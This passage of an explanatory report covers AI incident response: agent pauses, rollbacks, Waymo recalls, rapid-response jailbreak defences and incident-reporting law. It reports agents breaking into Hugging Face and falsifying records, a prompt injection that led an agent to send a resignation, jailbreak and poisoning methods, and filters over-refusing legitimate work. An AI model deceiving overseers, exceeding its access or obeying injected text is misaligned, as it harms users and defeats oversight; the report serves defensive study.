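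OpenAI uses a compromise for its research models. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This seems a sensible default, because the teams have to stop the agent if they are still uncertain, rather than let it run while they debate.

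OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system's first sign of trouble, so the pause could come an hour after that sign. That would have been fast enough to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which came more than 30 hours after the replayed alarm, but it would be too slow for an agent that can copy a database in ten minutes. The rule depends on staff following it, and OpenAI's staff let earlier warning signs pass in May.

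### What has to be ready beforehand

An operator can't roll back without an earlier version that still works. Engineers have to store the old model with its settings and instructions, and test it with the current software, because other parts of the product may have changed. They also need to know which faults the update fixed, because rolling back could restore them. For example, replacing a model that gives bad medical advice could bring back an older one that leaks personal data.

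Not every organisation can do this. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale from Microsoft of how well organisations manage their models. At the lowest level, staff release models by hand and do not track their performance. Such a team may struggle even to work out which version it was running last month.

A staged release limits the damage from a faulty update by giving it to a small share of users first. Jönsson and colleagues, who drew on workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies, recommend that teams set the thresholds for moving between stages in advance. Otherwise, a team that has worked for months on an update may interpret unclear results in its favour.

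The first stage of a release has to be large enough to reveal the problem. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and an update causes a serious failure in one of every 10,000. If 1% of conversations use the update, the team should expect one failure a day. The chance of at least one failure is 63% after one day and 95% after three, so a single day without a failure is weak evidence that the release is safe to expand. A full release would cause about 100 failures a day. A three-day trial would cause about three in total, but it reveals the problem only if someone recognises them.

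Users need a fallback if the service stops, such as an older model or a human operator. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend that contracts allow the developer to restrict access in an emergency, so that customers who lose access can't easily claim that the developer broke the contract.

Someone on duty must have the authority to stop the system. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment among the elements that developers' policies share. A written condition does little if the engineer on call has to wake an executive before acting. Competition also makes people hesitate, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, because a company that withdraws its model may lose customers to one that doesn't.

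A team can run a drill to test whether these measures work and to measure its response time rather than guess it. It can plant a harmless fault, let the alarm go off and time how long it takes to restore the old version.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough dates to reconstruct the company's response.

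| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Before release | Some expert testers feel that the model's behaviour is slightly off, but other tests look good |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises the problem and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback |
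| About Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finishes after around 24 hours |

Earlier detection would have helped more than a faster rollback. Detection took about three days and the response about two. OpenAI rolled back slowly to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. It says the new instructions mitigated "much of the negative impact" in the meantime, but gives no figure. If they halved the harm during the two-day response, those two days did as much harm as one day without the instructions, and the three days before detection accounted for 75% of the total.

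OpenAI could have detected the model's sycophancy before the release, but its release process had no test for it. OpenAI also overruled testers who were uneasy about the model because a small trial showed that users liked it. The trial was a poor way to detect sycophancy, since people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and it thinks they probably made the problem worse.

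A longer staged release would have reduced the number of people exposed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a stage covering 1% of them would have reached about 5 million. But if OpenAI had kept measuring only whether those users liked the model, it might still have released it to everyone. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases on qualitative evidence even when metrics look good.

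### Waymo's freeway pauses

Waymo knew for months that its cars sometimes drove into freeway construction zones, and its fix did not last. The events up to June come from Waymo's own chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars enter planned freeway closures in Phoenix six times |
| 20 April | Waymo's safety committee starts reviewing the events, which leads to temporary limits on freeway driving |
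| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway rides begin to resume |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
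| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricts Waymo's freeway driving |
| 17 November | The order becomes public, and Waymo says it has paused freeway rides in its other markets too |
| 20 November | Waymo announces two more recalls |

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives the dates of the November incidents. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety". Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the agency said earlier restrictions and fixes had not ended the pattern.

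In May, Waymo's committee met and restricted freeway driving the day after the incidents. In November, a Waymo car was still on a freeway the day after the Burlingame incident. The DMV, rather than an automated monitor, forced the stop with an order six days after the incident.

The delay was longer than six days if the April and November incidents were part of one continuing problem. The committee started its review nine days after the first event in April, and the DMV's order came 205 days after that. At least 37 of those days fell within the pause in May and June. Counted this way, detection was fast but an effective response took most of the year. Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", and they may have had a different technical cause, though the danger to construction workers is the same either way.

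Several cars often made the mistake on the same day, with five entries on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November. All of Waymo's cars run similar software, so one car's error is a strong warning about the others. A rule that closed the affected stretch of road to the whole fleet after the first entry each day could have prevented up to 12 of these 15 entries. The number would be lower if the cars entered within a short time of each other, or if the system did not recognise the first entry as a mistake. Waymo's chronology lists failure to recognise the construction zone as one possible cause, so a car's own sensors would be an unreliable trigger for the closure. Waymo's June fix included better advance information about planned closures and more remote help for cars that enter one.

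Waymo's two recalls in November concerned closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

Stopping the cars also had drawbacks. In May, riders lost freeway trips to San Francisco's airport over a holiday weekend. Waymo also claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven ones. If that held on freeways, someone who took an ordinary taxi instead would face more than five times the risk of such a crash. C would include that added risk and the lost fares. Waymo emphasised that the Burlingame incident caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent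 hazard" warning*). But the DMV was right to count near misses, because waiting for a collision before acting would be reckless with workers standing in the road.

It is hard to know when to restart. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but it has given no timeline. If a fault appears once every two weeks on average, there is a 5% chance of six weeks without it even if the fix did nothing. An operator would need six weeks without the fault to be 95% confident that the fix had helped at all, and 60 to be equally confident that it had cut the fault rate at least tenfold. Replaying recorded closures in simulation and testing with safety drivers can provide evidence faster, though neither fully reproduces normal service.

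### Does automatic response reduce harm?

There is good evidence that software can block dangerous actions. Anthropic's monitor blocked most of the dangerous commands that its paid testers approved, although no one would have been harmed if a command had got through. The tests of Claude's self-assessment showed that blocking works less well against people who try to get around it.

Evidence about whole incidents is much weaker. OpenAI's 30-minute limits are targets, and it has not published how long its pauses take. People, not software, decided on both the GPT-4o rollback and Waymo's pauses. Microsoft's study found faster repairs for incidents that monitors had reported, but it did not isolate the effect of automatic response. No published study seems to have compared the harm from similar AI incidents with and without automatic stopping.

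Another Waymo recall shows how long the response can take even when monitoring works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns software, first released on 20 August 2025, that could allow a car to drive past a stopped school bus. Waymo's field monitoring identified an event on 22 September in which a car moved off before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo later determined that this was the first known case of the fault, and it released corrected software on 5 November, 44 days after the event. An automatic alarm could have saved little of that time unless it also triggered an interim restriction, such as keeping cars away from school buses.

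A company could directly measure the benefit of immediate automatic pausing by choosing at random, for moderately serious alarms, whether software pauses the agent immediately or staff review the case first. It could then compare the two groups on how many unauthorised actions the agents completed after the alarm and how much legitimate work the pauses interrupted. It would be wrong to randomise the most dangerous cases, so the results would provide less evidence about them.

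### When stopping comes too late

Rolling back a model doesn't undo what it has already done, such as leaking a medical record or giving bad advice that someone acted on. Where such harm is possible, the check has to come before the action. One option is to delay the action instead of refusing it. Holding a suspicious bank transfer for an hour does little harm if the alarm is false, and leaves time to cancel the transfer if the alarm is true. Similarly, an agent can move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them.

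A developer mostly cannot stop people from using a model once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, have been published or leaked. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own computers, remove its safeguards and ignore a recall. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". The developer can shut down its own service and ask websites to remove the files, but existing copies will keep working.

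A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can first offer the model only through its own service and monitor its use. This lets the developer detect problems while it can still withdraw the model. The trial will miss some risks, because users of the service can't retrain the model as freely as people who have the weights.

Published weights can also endanger models that their developers still control. O'Brien and colleagues describe a fictional case in which attackers use a leaked model to devise prompts that defeat another company's filters. That company considers keeping access open for trusted customers, but withdraws its model completely because it decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

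## Updating defences after a new attack

Withdrawing a model is an expensive way to deal with a prompt that defeats its filters, so developers prefer to repair the filters. They have to keep doing it, because no filter has yet stopped every attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, point out that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences of the time within hours of their release. The problem remains. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a US think tank, reports that in April 2026 AISI took only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, not just one.)

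Peng and colleagues proposed that developers watch for new attacks and, after seeing only a few examples, block the whole class of attack, rather than look for a perfect fixed defence.

### From one example to a whole class

Suppose a user gets a chatbot to explain identity theft by presenting the request as fiction. Blocking that exact prompt would achieve little, because the user could change a few words or ask about a different crime. Rapid response has five steps:

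1. The developer finds a successful attack, for example by checking conversations after they end.
2. A language model summarises the attack's strategy and writes many similar prompts that ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues call this *jailbreak proliferation*.
3. The developer retrains the filter on these prompts and on harmless ones.
4. The developer runs the new filter on ordinary requests, and adjusts its threshold if it refuses too many.
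5. The new filter replaces the old one.

The second step matters because a filter trained on a single example may learn to flag the wrong feature, such as the topic of identity theft. Training it on hundreds of different crimes in the same fictional disguise makes it more likely to recognise the disguise. The filter also needs harmless examples, including fiction, or it may start blocking novelists' legitimate requests.

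### The 2024 experiment

To test the idea, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench. It covers six attack strategies, ranging from requests in cipher to conversations that move gradually towards a forbidden subject. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with a filter that checked the user's prompt. For each strategy, another model tried 1,000 times to write similar attacks.

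The researchers compared five ways of using these examples. They retrained the filter, had a model write text patterns that match the attacks, and trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. They also showed the filter the five most similar known attacks for each prompt, and added a safety reminder to the user's prompt.

Retraining the filter worked best. After one observed example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, and that of unseen variants, such as a different cipher, more than 15-fold. Text patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold but did much worse on the variants, probably because they depend on particular wording.

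Without the generated examples, the retrained filter let through 12% of attacks, averaged over familiar and unseen variants. With the full set, it let through about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the examples helped less. Attacks succeeded about 40% less often with the strongest model than with the weakest.

The factor of 240 is imprecise. The researchers tested each strategy on 100 harmful requests per model, so only a handful of attacks can have succeeded after the update, and a few more or fewer would change the factor a lot. The unseen variants also only imitate attackers who adapt, because the researchers chose them in advance and no attacker got to study the new filter.

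All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests, retraining the least. But the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of chatbot conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have partly adjusted to that collection, so refusals could rise more on requests from other sources.

### Noticing the first success

The procedure assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards, even if it could not do so in time to stop the answer. This is plausible, since a later check can read the finished answer and use a slower model, but the experiment did not test the assumption. It treated one model's verdict on whether an attack had worked as correct, so the results leave out attacks that nobody notices.

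The developer doesn't have to notice every success, because one example is enough to start. If a later check catches each successful attack with probability r, the attack succeeds

1 / r

times on average, counting the one that the check catches. With a recall of 78%, the figure for Claude's self-assessment against a stronger classifier, that is 1.3 times. With a recall of 10%, it is 10 times. If the check can't recognise a class of attack at all, the developer never gets its first example.

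Detectors are likely to catch the smallest share of attacks when the attacks are of a new kind. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a detector designed for new attacks. It takes prompts that produced a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request with others, and checks whether the rest of the prompt still gets a model to answer. It caught 95.9% of the successful jailbreaks in their main collection, and 51% and 79% of those from two kinds of machine-generated attack that were not in the collection. A conventional filter caught 10% and 14% of the successful jailbreaks from those two kinds.

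Even with a recall of 51%, the detector would flag a repeated attack after about two successes. Picking it out from the false alarms is harder, because successful attacks are rare and the detector's false-positive rate was 1%. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using the detector to alert analysts to possible new threats, and doubt that it is suitable for retraining filters automatically. They ran it on a small model from 2023, so its recall on today's models could be quite different.

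Developers have other ways to learn about attacks, which matter most for attacks that their own monitors miss. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for people who report universal jailbreaks, and contracts with firms that monitor public forums and black markets. Anthropic has also improved its safeguards using a universal jailbreak that US and UK government testers developed.

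OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tries to find attacks on its Atlas browser before anyone uses them. In Atlas, an AI agent reads pages and acts for the user. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. OpenAI trained a model to invent such attacks and test them on a simulated agent. In one test, an agent asked to write an out-of-office reply instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

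OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and gave the updated version to all Atlas users. This approach lets OpenAI update its defences before an attack harms a user, but it protects only against attacks that OpenAI's model can generate. The announcement gives no figure for how much the update reduced successful attacks.

### Updates to Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has tested rapid response on its own filters. It took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks by outside testers and split them by date. It generated variations on the older half, retrained the filter on those variations and tested it on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

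Splitting by date makes this a better test than a random split, because a real filter also has to use past attacks to stop future ones. But the newer attacks were written before the filter was retrained, so the test does not show how well the filter would stop attackers who adapt to it.

Creating the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took one or two hours. Putting it into production could take days. If deployment takes three days, creating and evaluating the filter account for less than 4% of the response time, so faster training would hardly shorten the exposure window. A developer would gain more from approving and releasing updates faster.

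Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 suggests that a technical fix can also be the easier part of responding to an attack. Within days of the model's release, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got around its safeguards against cyberattacks. According to CNAS, Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The US Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. It was still unavailable on 26 June.

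Anthropic later trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the technique had only allowed routine defensive work. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its account is correct, the withdrawal did more harm than the jailbreak. Either way, outsiders found the bypass, and disagreement over its severity made the response harder.

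### Defence changes in an online game

Tests on recorded attacks can't show what happens when attackers keep trying after an update. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied this in Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player protected a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and tried to break into other players' accounts with prompt injections. After a successful attack, the victim could read the attack's full text and rewrite the instructions.

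The researchers grouped near-identical attacks into families. They compared each family's success rate against a defender before and after that defender made a change, and against other defenders over the same periods. In 218 breaches, the family attacked the same defender both before and after the change.

| Success rate of the attack family | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
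| Against the defender who made the change | 54% | 24% |
| Against other defenders | 30% | 28% |

The success rate fell by 30 percentage points for the defenders who made a change and by 2 points for the others, a difference of 28 points. The main estimate of this difference is 24.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.3 to 36.2 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. That estimate uses the 203 breaches, involving 123 defenders, for which all four kinds of attack were available, and gives more weight to breaches with more information.

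When defenders made no change after a breach, later attacks from the same family succeeded 55% of the time. That is close to the 54% in the table, so it seems unlikely that the attacks became less effective with time. The revised defences still failed against about a quarter of attacks, which made them roughly as strong as other players' defences.

Many accounts never got a new defence. The study followed 12,531 breaches, and the owner returned to the game within a week after only 27% of them.

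| Time since the breach | Changed defence, all breaches | Changed defence, owner returned within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% | 32% |
| 24 hours | 17% | 62% |
| 7 days | 21% | 78% |

Players who came back often acted quickly, but about four in five breached accounts still had their old defence after a week, mainly because nobody was there to respond. An AI provider can avoid this by updating one filter for all its customers, but a company that writes its own safety instructions has to assign someone to maintain them.

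A randomised trial would be stronger evidence. The players chose whether and when to change their defences, and the attackers chose whether to return. If the best attackers moved on to easier accounts after a change, the success rate would have fallen even if the new defence was no better. Comparing each defender with their own earlier record accounts for fixed differences in skill between defenders, but not for changes in who attacks them.

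The 203 breaches were also unusual in that they involved more heavily used attacks and more experienced players. The median time from breach to change was 16.8 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for all breaches that led to a change within a week. Five of the 62 attack families had 45% of the weight in the estimate, although leaving out any one of them still gave a fall of at least 22 points. All the players had chosen to join a game about attacking AI, with virtual money at stake and models from 2023. They rewrote instructions by hand instead of retraining a filter, so the study supports updating defences in general more than it supports Peng and colleagues' procedure.

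Even so, the game shows what happens after a defence changes better than a benchmark does. Real people chose the attacks, gained something when they succeeded, and could try something else when they failed. The comparison with other defenders also accounts for changes that affected everyone, such as an attack becoming less popular. A provider could run a proper trial by giving an updated filter to a random half of its accounts first and comparing how often the attack succeeded in each half. It should do this only for attacks that cause little harm.

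### How attackers adapt

An update helps less against attacks that differ more from the one the defender saw. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the factor of 240 fell to 15 for unseen variants. In the game, changing a defence reduced the success of the exact same text by 47.4 points, but by only 16.5 points when the researchers defined a family more loosely. The comparison is rough because these estimates come from partly different breaches, but the direction is the same.

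Attacks also change gradually even when no one is targeting a particular filter. Piet and colleagues trained a filter on one month of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from 2023, then tested it unchanged on data from the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained it every week, using its own classifications as labels, it missed 0.3% overall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which was as good as retraining with human labels. In the final month, monthly retraining did as well as weekly.

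This method takes little effort to keep up with slow change, but it needs enough human-labelled data at the start. With only one week of human labels, the self-trained filter caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% for a filter that was never retrained. A filter trained on its own verdicts can also learn to repeat its mistakes. The test was also fairly easy. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks used one of 76 templates with different harmful requests inserted, so the filter had often seen the template before, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the filter.

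Attackers also learn from each other. When an attack broke a player's defence in Tensor Trust, that player used it against someone else within a week 10% of the time. A hijack is an attack that makes the model grant access directly. In 23.2% of successful hijacks, the player had received the attack before first using it. Showing victims the full text of an attack helped them repair their defences but also gave them a working attack. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether a description of the technique would be enough for repair.

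An attacker who knows how rapid response works may target the update process. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, lists a June 2026 paper, *Rapid Poison*, on corrupting the data that rapid response systems learn from. A developer that automatically retrains on whatever its monitor flags is more exposed than one whose staff check the examples first.

### When one success is enough

Rapid response lets some attacks succeed before the developer blocks the rest. That is acceptable if each success does little harm, but not if a single answer is enough to cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone in such cases.

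Anthropic's test figures show how much this matters. Suppose someone needs 24 harmful answers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. At a success rate of 11%, that takes about 220 attempts on average. At 0.53%, it takes about 4,500, which gives monitors far more chances to notice and suspend the account. But someone who needs only one answer has a 41% chance of getting it within 100 attempts, even with the updated filter:

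1 − 0.9947¹⁰⁰ ≈ 41%.

An attacker who finds a new universal jailbreak can do much better than this, because it will keep working until the next update.

Anthropic based its 2025 safeguards on the assumption that someone building a biological or chemical weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which could still mean 36 to 73 days a year. The days without a jailbreak would disrupt a project that needs steady help, but someone who needs only one afternoon of help could wait for the next jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a small amount of help is enough.

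Some attacks also have no quick fix. Anthropic's plan allows one to ten days for many filter updates, but weeks to months for attacks that require a new kind of defence. Its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4 lets assessors raise the rating when no fix is likely soon. Until a fix is available, the developer has to limit access or accept the risk.

### More wrongful refusals

Retraining a filter on more attacks can also make it block more harmless requests. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the false-positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Most people's requests are much further from the forbidden subject, so the overall rise would be smaller, but biologists would notice it. Anthropic thought that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably help.

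A developer can also choose to refuse more requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic set a larger "safety margin" than for earlier models, so a cybersecurity request has to look very clearly safe to get through. This catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate security work. The developer can reverse such a choice later. Anthropic has since adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests than it did at launch.

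Small increases in a filter's false-positive rate can add up over frequent updates without any single check revealing the problem. Suppose a provider updates its filter every week, and each update raises the rate by 0.02 percentage points, which is too little to stop a release. After a year the rate is 1.04 points higher, and a service with 10 million harmless conversations a day wrongly refuses 104,000 more of them daily. The provider should therefore compare each new filter with the original as well as with last week's version.

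## Incident reporting and shared incident records

A company that repairs its own AI system doesn't protect others whose systems have the same fault. Suppose an update makes a diagnostic model miss sepsis at 40 hospitals, and a monitor at one of them detects the problem. That hospital can tell the supplier, which can warn its other customers. The supplier can also report to a regulator, which may pass the information on. If neither warns them, the other 39 hospitals may still read about the problem in the news or a public database.

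Automation helps mainly at the start and end of incident reporting. Monitors detect faults and keep the logs needed to explain them, and other software scans the news for incidents and sorts them into categories. In between, people still decide whether an event counts as an incident and whom to tell.

### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system causes harm. Definitions differ on whether to include near misses, which are events that could easily have caused harm but didn't. Sidhu and colleagues compare several definitions in their July 2026 review of the field. The OECD counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near harm. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, define only the serious events that companies have to report, not incidents in general.

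Suppose an AI agent controls a city's water pumps. It misreads a sensor and orders every pump to stop, and an engineer cancels the order with a minute to spare.

| Definition | What it covers | Does the near miss count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Yes, if someone submits it |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Events that lead to harm, including disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
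| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | No |
| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Injury or death from loss of control or from access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception of the developer | No |

Neither the EU's law nor California's SB 53 would require a report, so other cities might never hear that their pumps could fail in the same way. If the pumps had stopped for an hour, the event would meet the OECD's definition of an incident but probably not the EU's definition of a serious incident, because the disruption would not have been irreversible. If someone had died as a result, it would meet the EU's definition too. California would receive a report only if the agent ran on one of the powerful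 models that SB 53 covers, and the model's developer learned of the death and treated it as a loss of control.

The deception category is the only part of SB 53's incident definition that doesn't require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to elicit such behaviour don't count. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked whether the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents qualified. They thought the deception was arguable and the increase in catastrophic risk harder to show. New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so a gap in it affects all three states.

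A California emergency-services official told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the news site Mission Local. Later that month METR published its finding that the agents had falsified records, which strengthens the case for deception but not necessarily for catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that under such a law companies have to report only once they have established the facts, even though the purpose of a report is to bring them out.

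The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI's request for a stronger law. A state report in November recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Neither recommendation is law yet.

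### Legal duties in December 2026

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but see below |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
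| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The EU's incident reporting deadlines probably have little practical effect so far. In July, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 73, which covers incident reporting, or Article 72, which requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* therefore lists both as in force since August 2026.

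However, both duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Authorities can therefore probably enforce the duties against few providers, if any, before December 2027. The EU also postponed the requirement for technical documentation, which includes the Article 72 monitoring plan. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for the plan.

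Many systems may remain exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the requirements will cover systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them after the new date. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the requirements as long as it didn't substantially change the design. Separate rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that developers who sign the EU's code of practice for these models agree to manage systemic risks, partly by reporting incidents.

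California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither law limits how long detection may take, so a developer that took 60 days to notice an incident and another 15 to report it would still meet California's deadline. Good monitoring therefore speeds up reporting more than a shorter legal deadline would.

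California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, even if no incident has occurred. These summaries are normally due every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and go to the same office that receives the incident reports. They could warn officials about agents that haven't yet caused harm, if the developer has assessed the risk honestly.

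A White House memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, gave US federal agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for the "high-impact" AI they use, including ongoing checks for poor performance and harm. Agencies must stop using systems that don't meet these requirements. The memorandum doesn't require AI companies to report incidents in products that agencies don't use.

### What minutes, days and weeks are for

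OpenAI aims to pause a suspicious agent within about an hour of the first sign of trouble, while California allows 15 days for an incident report. The time limits differ because alarms and reports have different purposes. An alarm lets the operator stop the agent before it does more damage, even if nobody yet knows why it misbehaved. A report within 24 hours gives police or emergency services a chance to protect people who are still in danger. A 15-day deadline allows time to find a probable cause, which other companies need to check their own systems.

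The longer deadline can be costly when many organisations share a fault. In the sepsis example, suppose each of the other 39 hospitals misses three extra patients a day. If they hear nothing for 15 days, they miss

39 × 3 × 15 = 1,755 patients.

A warning after three days would reduce this to 351. The supplier can reach all its customers in an hour, so it should warn them before it has a full explanation and before it writes to a regulator.

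A fast report to the government may not reach other companies. SB 53 allows California to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't require it to warn other developers. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. From 1 January 2027 the state must publish an anonymized annual summary that combines many incidents. If a developer discovers an incident on 2 January 2027 and reports it by 17 January, other companies may have to wait until January 2028 for the summary, which may not show which kind of system failed.

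*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates reporting arrangements partly on whether formal channels exist for sharing reports and whether officials have published records of handling specific incidents. These tests are useful because a law can require prompt reports without ensuring that anyone reads them. California must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, treats how to triage incident information as one of the main design choices the state still has to make.

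### Collecting incidents automatically

Public databases can collect incident reports without relying on companies to submit them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans reputable news outlets for reports of harm involving AI. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and runs a leaderboard to encourage them. The AI Incident Tracker, from researchers at MIT, uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports. Its categories include who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and which of seven risk domains it belongs to.

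A language model can classify thousands of reports much faster than people can, but the resulting statistics are only as good as its labels. Sidhu and colleagues describe the OECD and MIT systems without giving an accuracy figure for either. Even a fairly accurate classifier can distort a trend. Suppose it recognises 90% of fraud cases and wrongly labels 5% of other reports as fraud. If 50 of 1,000 reports one year concern fraud, it counts about 93:

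0.90 × 50 + 0.05 × 950 = 92.5.

If the number of fraud cases doubles to 100 the next year, it counts 135, so the published figure rises by only 46%.

The classifier's accuracy is also hard to measure because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes for this reason, though nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. A fair test would have several people label a sample of reports independently, then check whether the model's labels differ from theirs more than their labels differ from one another.

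Better labels would not correct for gaps in news coverage. Suppose journalists cover half of all robotaxi crashes but only 1% of cases in which software wrongly refuses someone a benefit. In a year with 20 crashes and 1,000 wrongful refusals, the database would contain ten of each. A reader might conclude that the two problems were equally common, even though there were 50 times as many refusals. The real coverage rates are unknown, but crashes are probably overrepresented, since they have witnesses, while a person who is refused a benefit may not know that software was involved.

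News-based databases also miss most of what happens inside AI companies. The Hugging Face break-in had an outside victim, but an agent that escapes a sandbox and is caught an hour later may leave no public trace. These databases are therefore a reasonable source of examples and of evidence that a kind of harm occurs, but a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes that officials use incident data to declare phases, much as health authorities do in an epidemic, rather than only storing records. The paper acknowledges that its method works best with reports in real time or close to it. Neither 15-day deadlines nor annual summaries would provide that.

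### Why the records are hard to combine

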